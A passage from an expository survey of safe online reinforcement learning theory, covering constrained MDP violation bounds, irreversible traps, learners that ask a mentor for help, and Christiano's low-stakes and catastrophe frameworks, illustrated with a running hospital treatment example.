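The limit on each count grows like 1/ε⁷, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 128, compared with 4 for a limit that grows like 1/ε². It also includes a factor of the horizon to the 25th power. Kitamura and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with 30 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and one constraint. If some policy in a problem of this size satisfied the constraint with a margin of 1, the limit would be about 10³⁹ violations above 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of violations is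 still finite in the long run, but the limit is too large to restrict harm in practice.

Both strong totals grow at most like T^(6/7), by the same area argument as for ordinary Uniform-PAC bounds. Kitamura and colleagues don't know whether the difference from √T comes from their proof or from a limitation of this kind of method.

In the experiment, Kitamura and colleagues also removed each of the three ingredients in turn. Without regularisation, the learner failed to converge. With a conventional exploration bonus, it learned slowly, and with fixed settings it converged to a biased solution. The plots show a single run, though the researchers report similar results with other random seeds.

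### Aiming below the limit

A learner can also reduce violations by aiming for a stricter limit than the real one. If the hospital aimed for 6% complications, an error of half a percentage point would still leave it within the 7% limit. But a permanent margin means fewer cures in every episode. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses a limit tightened by a fixed amount, and its regret bound contains a term proportional to that amount times the number of episodes.

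*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, a regularised algorithm that reduces its safety margin over time. The margin shrinks like t^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors, which is slow enough to cover the learner's remaining errors in each late episode. Each episode's margin has to cover that episode's own error because strong totals, unlike weak ones, don't let a proof use a large margin in one episode to offset an error in another.

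Zuo and colleagues prove that strong violation grows no faster than a power of log T, while strong regret grows like T^(5/6). Because log T increases without limit, this bound still allows infinitely many violations. They also prove that, with settings chosen for a target accuracy ε, the policy reached after on the order of log(1/ε)/ε⁴ episodes satisfies the constraint and has a reward gap of order ε.

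Their experiment used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, and they averaged the results over five runs. FlexDOME kept its violations near zero, while UOpt-RPGPD and the basic primal-dual method oscillated. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵. Without that scaling, even if the margin's problem-dependent constant were only 1, the margin would exceed 5, the highest total the constraint could reach, for the first 270,000 episodes, and no policy could meet it. The experiment supports the idea of a shrinking margin, but it doesn't test the version covered by the theorem.

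The table compares the strong bounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Values at a million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √T | √T | 1,000 for both |
| Stradi and colleagues | √T | √T | 1,000 for both |
| Müller and colleagues | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | 380,000 for both |
| Kitamura and colleagues | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | 139,000 for both |
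| Zuo and colleagues | T^(5/6) | Nearly constant | 100,000 for regret |

Zuo and colleagues also list √T for both totals for the method in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025), which handles constraints that an adversary can change between episodes. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves bounds of about √T for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees information about each patient before choosing a treatment. No method in Zuo and colleagues' comparison combines √T regret with nearly constant strong violation.

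### No violations at all, given a safe policy

A learner with no prior knowledge of its environment can't avoid every violation because, as Müller and colleagues note, it has to try an action at least once to discover that it is unsafe. Methods that guarantee no violations during learning therefore need some knowledge in advance.

The first algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, starts with a policy known to be strictly below the limit and with that policy's expected cost. (An extension drops the requirement to know the cost.) It estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically:

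1. It uses the safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit.
2. From then on, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward.

With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy the algorithm uses exceeds the limit in any of the T episodes, and the algorithm's reward regret is of order √T.

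In the hospital, the mild treatment is the safe policy, and the midpoint between 2% and 7% is 4.5%. Once the pessimistic estimate for the mild treatment falls to 4.5%, the hospital can start giving a few patients the strong treatment. Even if the strong treatment harmed everyone who received it, giving it to 2.6% of patients would keep the overall rate within 7%. As evidence accumulates, the hospital can raise this share towards one half.

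The length of the first stage depends on the margin between the safe policy's cost and the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on that length is about 800 patients for the mild treatment, whose margin is 0.05. If the mild treatment caused complications in 6.9% of patients, the margin would be 0.001 and the bound would be two million, so a safe policy that barely meets the limit is of little use as a starting point.

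*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) also relies on a baseline policy, in a setting where an adversary can change the losses between episodes. The learner mixes this baseline with its own policy, and the regret bound includes a separate term for the reward lost by using the baseline.

The second algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues can run without being given a safe policy, as long as one exists and its expected cost is known. Its reward regret is again of order √T, and its total violation stays below a constant however long the run is. But this is the weak total, so the hospital that alternates between its treatments would satisfy the same kind of guarantee.

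Even a guarantee of zero violations covers only the safety constraint. The first algorithm's reward regret can still grow like √T, so the bound allows it to return infinitely often to policies that are safe but cure few patients. Patients can also be harmed without any violation. When the hospital first gives the strong treatment to 2.6% of patients, about 26 of the next 1,000 receive it, and the hospital would stay within its limit even if the treatment harmed all of them.

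## What if a single mistake cannot be undone?

When a patient dies after a wrong treatment, nobody can undo the death, but the hospital's learner still has the same treatments, with the same cure rates, for the next patient. The guarantees so far rely on this kind of recovery. In an episodic problem, the environment resets after H steps, so one bad episode adds at most H to the regret. UCRL2 works without resets, but its regret bound contains the diameter D, the travel time between the most distant states. If the learner can't return from some state, D is infinite and so is the bound.

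Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm. In the hospital, a treatment that bred a resistant infection and forced the hospital to close permanently would break this assumption.

### A choice the learner cannot take back

A 2025 sequel by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a high reward at every later step and the other to a low one, and the learner doesn't know which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the wrong choice at the first step gives a regret of about T over T steps. A learner that tosses a coin to choose has an expected regret of about T/2, and a learner that favours one action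 has a higher expected regret if that action is the bad one.

Waiting doesn't help either. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5 per step and leaves the choice open, while a risky action leads permanently to a reward of 1 per step in one world and 0 in another. Until the learner takes the risky action, its observations are the same in both worlds, so the probability q that it takes the risky action during the first T/2 steps is also the same.

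- If the risky action leads to 0, taking it in the first half of the run loses 0.5 per step for at least T/2 steps. Expected regret is at least qT/4.
- If the risky action leads to 1, leaving it untried in the first half loses just as much. Expected regret is at least (1 − q)T/4.

The two lower bounds add up to T/4, so expected regret is at least T/8 in one of the worlds, or 125,000 over a million steps. An ordinary bandit learner can try a doubtful treatment a few times and then go back to the other one. Here, a single try shows the learner which world it is in, but after that it can no longer choose between the treatments.

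An optimistic learner takes the risky action almost at once, because it values an untried action as highly as it can. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that agents designed for sublinear regret in environments without traps are well known to fall into traps in environments that have them.

A mistake can also do lasting damage without ending everything. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Influential Bandits*, study bandits in which using one arm changes the later losses from the others, as when viewers who have just watched a horror film tire of similar ones. In their two-armed example, using the wrong arm once, at the first step, adds 0.25 to the loss at every later step, even if the learner plays perfectly from then on, so the regret after a million steps is at least 250,000. No algorithm can reliably avoid this,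 because it has no information about the arms at the first step. However, the best possible total loss by then is about 125 billion, so Sato and Ito consider linear regret close to optimal in this problem.

### Optimal from inside the trap

Kakade's mistake count compares the learner with the best it could do from its current state. Inside a trap, every action is equally bad, so any choice there is optimal. If the learner picks the wrong action at the first step of Heaven or Hell, it makes only one mistake, although its regret is about T. In other problems, the learner's policy may already be heading for the trap some steps earlier. Those steps count as mistakes too, but no more of them than fit into the planning horizon. A learner can therefore satisfy a small mistake bound of this kind and still lose nearly all the reward it could have earned.

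Plaut and colleagues (2025) group such measures with resets and reachable states as ways of assuming that every error is recoverable. Sato and Ito warn against making the same mistake in proofs by comparing each choice with the best choice in the state the learner has reached. This comparison leaves out the better state that the learner might have reached with different earlier choices.

Lattimore and Hutter call a policy asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the best possible value. This standard also measures the best possible value from the agent's current state. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". They prove that even this lenient standard is dangerous for an agent that must meet it in every computable environment. If the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent either is destroyed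 or permanently loses any real opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that couldn't destroy itself would have lost most of its normal abilities. They prove a slightly weaker result for the standard that requires convergence only on average.

The proof is similar to the argument that a bandit learner can never stop retrying a bad arm. If the agent tried some course of action only finitely often, there would be a computable environment that had behaved exactly like the true one so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must keep trying. If each try has at least probability ε of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to zero as N grows.

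An agent can avoid this outcome if its designer gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that maximises expected reward, weighted by its beliefs about the environment. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another might start to give 1 at some unknown step, or never. After a failed test at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to the second action never giving 1. It expects to lose more reward than it gains from another test, so it stops testing. It may then miss a better action forever, as the hospital can after a clinical trial.

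### Adding up small risks

Suppose each wrong treatment has a 1% chance of closing the hospital. The probability that the hospital is still open after N wrong treatments is 0.99^N.

| Wrong treatments | Probability that the hospital is still open |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 4,050 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

In its first million patients, the hospital that errs at the powers of two makes 20 mistakes, and the one that errs at the squares makes 1,000. UBEV's mistakes are capped at 4,050. Infinitely many such mistakes make closure certain, but a cap of 4,050 hardly helps. Even with roughly 970 mistakes, UBEV's typical count, the chance of staying open is only 0.006%. The hospital that errs at the powers of two never stops making mistakes, yet it has a better than even chance of still being open after 100 billion billion patients.

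In general, let p_t be the chance of disaster at decision t, given that none has happened before. The probability of survival is then the product

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)…

If S is the sum of all these chances, the product is at least 1 − S and at most e^(−S). When S is 0.01, the hospital's probability of survival is at least 99%. When S is 5, it is at most 0.7%, and when S is infinite, it is zero.

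So the sum of the chances must stay small, which is stricter than requiring each chance to shrink towards zero. If p_t is 0.1/√t, the chances add up to about 200 over a million decisions. If p_t is 0.01/t, they add up to only 0.14 over the first million, but the sum grows without limit. If p_t is 0.01/t², the sum never exceeds 0.017, so the hospital survives with probability above 98% however long it operates.

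If some decision is perfectly safe and we define the optimality gap of each decision as its chance of disaster, then S is the regret. Long-run survival therefore requires constant regret, with a constant far below 1. The limit of 405 that UBEV achieves on ordinary regret in the hospital example would be too high to be useful here.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues make this product the learner's objective. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input of n numbers, such as a patient's measurements, and picks an action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe, even if the rounds aren't independent. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

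The learner can instead ask a mentor, who shows which action they would take for the current input. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to tend to zero, so that the learner becomes self-sufficient.

To decide when to ask the mentor, the learner has to apply what it learned from one input to others. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that using the mentor's action for one patient on another changes the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two patients' measurements.

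This assumption isn't enough. For any algorithm that asks the mentor questions in a share of rounds that tends to zero, the worst-case regret provably tends to 1. This means that in the worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

For example, suppose the input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and L is 1. Divide the range into 20,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which. The risk of the other action is zero at the edges of the section and rises to 1 in 40,000 in the middle, averaging 1 in 80,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds learns the safe action in at most 5% of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and about 475,000 of its guesses are wrong. The risks of those wrong guesses add up to about 5.9, so the learner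 has only about a 0.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

If there were as many sections as rounds, the risks would be so small that a learner that always chose wrongly would survive with a probability of at least about 61%. In the proof, the number of sections therefore grows faster than the number of questions but slower than the number of rounds, T.

The mentor in this example could be following any of 2^20,000 rules. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the learner knows a more limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. The class must meet one of two conditions:

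- Its Littlestone dimension is finite. This is the number of wrong predictions that the best possible learner would make in the worst case if it saw the right answer after every round.
- Its VC dimension is finite and the inputs are "smooth". The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Smoothness means that the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region.

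The algorithm combines two existing ideas. The first is Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. To keep these weights up to date, the algorithm asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds. The second is to ask the mentor whenever an input is unfamiliar, meaning the mentor has never shown the proposed action on a sufficiently similar input.

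Hedge limits how often the learner differs from the mentor, and the similarity check limits the risk each time it does. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner differs from the mentor in about T^(1/(2n+1)) rounds, at a risk of at most about T^(−2/(2n+1)) each. The number of these rounds grows with T, but the risk in each falls faster, so the total extra risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and tends to zero. The learner asks at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions.

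"Tends to zero" here means as the planned length of the run, T, grows. The learner knows T beforehand and is more careful from the start when T is larger. Within a run, its accumulated risk never falls, because later rounds can't remove the risk from earlier ones.

### Earning reward as well

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may still earn little reward. Plaut and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that must also earn reward, in an environment with irreversible effects, no resets and infinitely many states. They define regret as the mentor's total reward on the mentor's own path minus the learner's total reward on the learner's own path, both counted from the start of the run. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the regret is about T, which correctly reflects the learner's loss.

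They prove that if an algorithm's total extra risk is at most R in every catastrophe problem of the earlier kind, its regret here is at most (T + 1)R. The factor T appears because one irreversible error can reduce the reward at every remaining step. If the total extra risk stayed at 1% for runs of every length, the regret could be 0.01T, which is linear. This argument therefore gives sublinear regret in reward only if the total risk tends to zero. A sublinear total is not enough, because if the risks added up to √T, the average risk per round would vanish but the learner would still almost certainly suffer a catastrophe.

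The resulting algorithm works much like the one from 2024. It asks fewer questions, at a slightly higher risk. With a million rounds, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the sizes of the policy class and the input space, the bounds give these values:

| | 1 measurement per input | 10 measurements per input |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 algorithm: extra risk | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 2024 algorithm: questions | 100,000 | 720,000 |
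| 2025 algorithm: extra risk | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 2025 algorithm: questions | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| 2025 algorithm: regret in reward | 32,000 | 530,000 |

With ten measurements, neither algorithm guarantees much. The learner may ask questions in more than half of the rounds, and the logarithm alone, about 14, raises the limit on the extra risk above 1. The number of questions grows so quickly because the learner has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that collecting examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

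### When no single decision matters much

Low regret can be enough if every decision is minor. In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Christiano's formal goal is a regret bound. Over T decisions, an AI system should come within about ρk√T of the total value that a well-behaved system would achieve, where ρ is the most that a single decision can change this value and k is the number of decisions made before retraining can take effect. For a million decisions worth up to 1 each, the bound is 1,000 if k is 1 and 100,000 if k is 100, or 0.1% and 10% of the total at stake.

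ρ includes a decision's effects on the future, so this bound covers irreversible harm. But if one decision could destroy the value of all the others, ρ would be a million. With k at 1, the bound would then be a billion, a thousand times the total value at stake, so it would still hold but would no longer limit anything.

Christiano argues that when stakes are low, the system can simply keep learning from the decisions that come up. It may behave badly when conditions change, but it does little damage before it adapts. The √T rate has been proved only for models simpler than neural networks, and for neural networks he relies on a heuristic argument. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a large risk. Even if the world could change only slowly, an AI system could still cause serious harm through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. The example with 20,000 sections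 shows a related danger, since no single guess in it has a risk above 1 in 40,000.

Christiano doesn't claim that low regret is enough in general, and he treats high stakes as a separate problem. His 2016 post *Learning with Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we won't accept it even once, such as a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The post counts a single catastrophe as failure and evaluates an algorithm by its probability of failure and its total reward if it doesn't fail.

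The learner in this model gets help only before it acts, because nobody has time to review each decision. Before each episode, it can submit imagined sequences of events to a judge, who identifies the catastrophic ones. In principle, it could check its responses in every possible environment and learn to avoid the catastrophic ones without causing a real catastrophe. This search would take exponentially long, so Christiano suggests training an adversary to look for situations in which the learner fails. He expects this won't work on its own.

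His model also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader points out in a comment under the post that this is a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can produce any outcome, no such policy exists.

### How good the mentor has to be

The learner's guarantee is relative to the mentor, so the mentor's own risk matters most. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the probability of surviving a million rounds is only 37%, and a learner with zero regret does no better. Raising that probability to 99% would require a mentor whose risk per round is about one in a hundred million. A doctor who is right about almost every patient may still have a much higher risk than that.

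Cohen and colleagues also use a mentor, and they say the mentor should suit the danger, for example a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. Their agent, Mentee, defers to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choice. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and almost never defers. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it did better than a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

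Instead of demonstrating what to do, a mentor could watch the learner and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognise the danger. But a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if the learner proposed them. In that case, asking for a demonstration is safer than asking for approval.

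In both papers, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor always answers in time and always gives the same answer for the same input. But a doctor might become careless after the thousandth question, and the driver of a speeding car may have no time to answer. The learner must also recognise unfamiliar cases. Plaut and colleagues note that a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose sharply between those sizes, however, a system that compared only size would treat the spots as alike despite their very different risks. Their 2025 algorithm requires perfect measures of similarity, and they compare this requirement to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem.

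Even a perfectly safe mentor may limit how well the learner does. If the mentor always gives the standard treatment, a learner that copies the mentor has zero regret by this measure, even if a new treatment would cure 10% more patients. Plaut and colleagues report that Kosoy (2019) proved a stronger result for problems with finitely many states, where the learner can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

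Constrained learners need a known safe policy before they start, whereas the learners of Plaut and colleagues rely on a human mentor who already has one. For high-stakes uses of AI, they want a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole run, and they suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.
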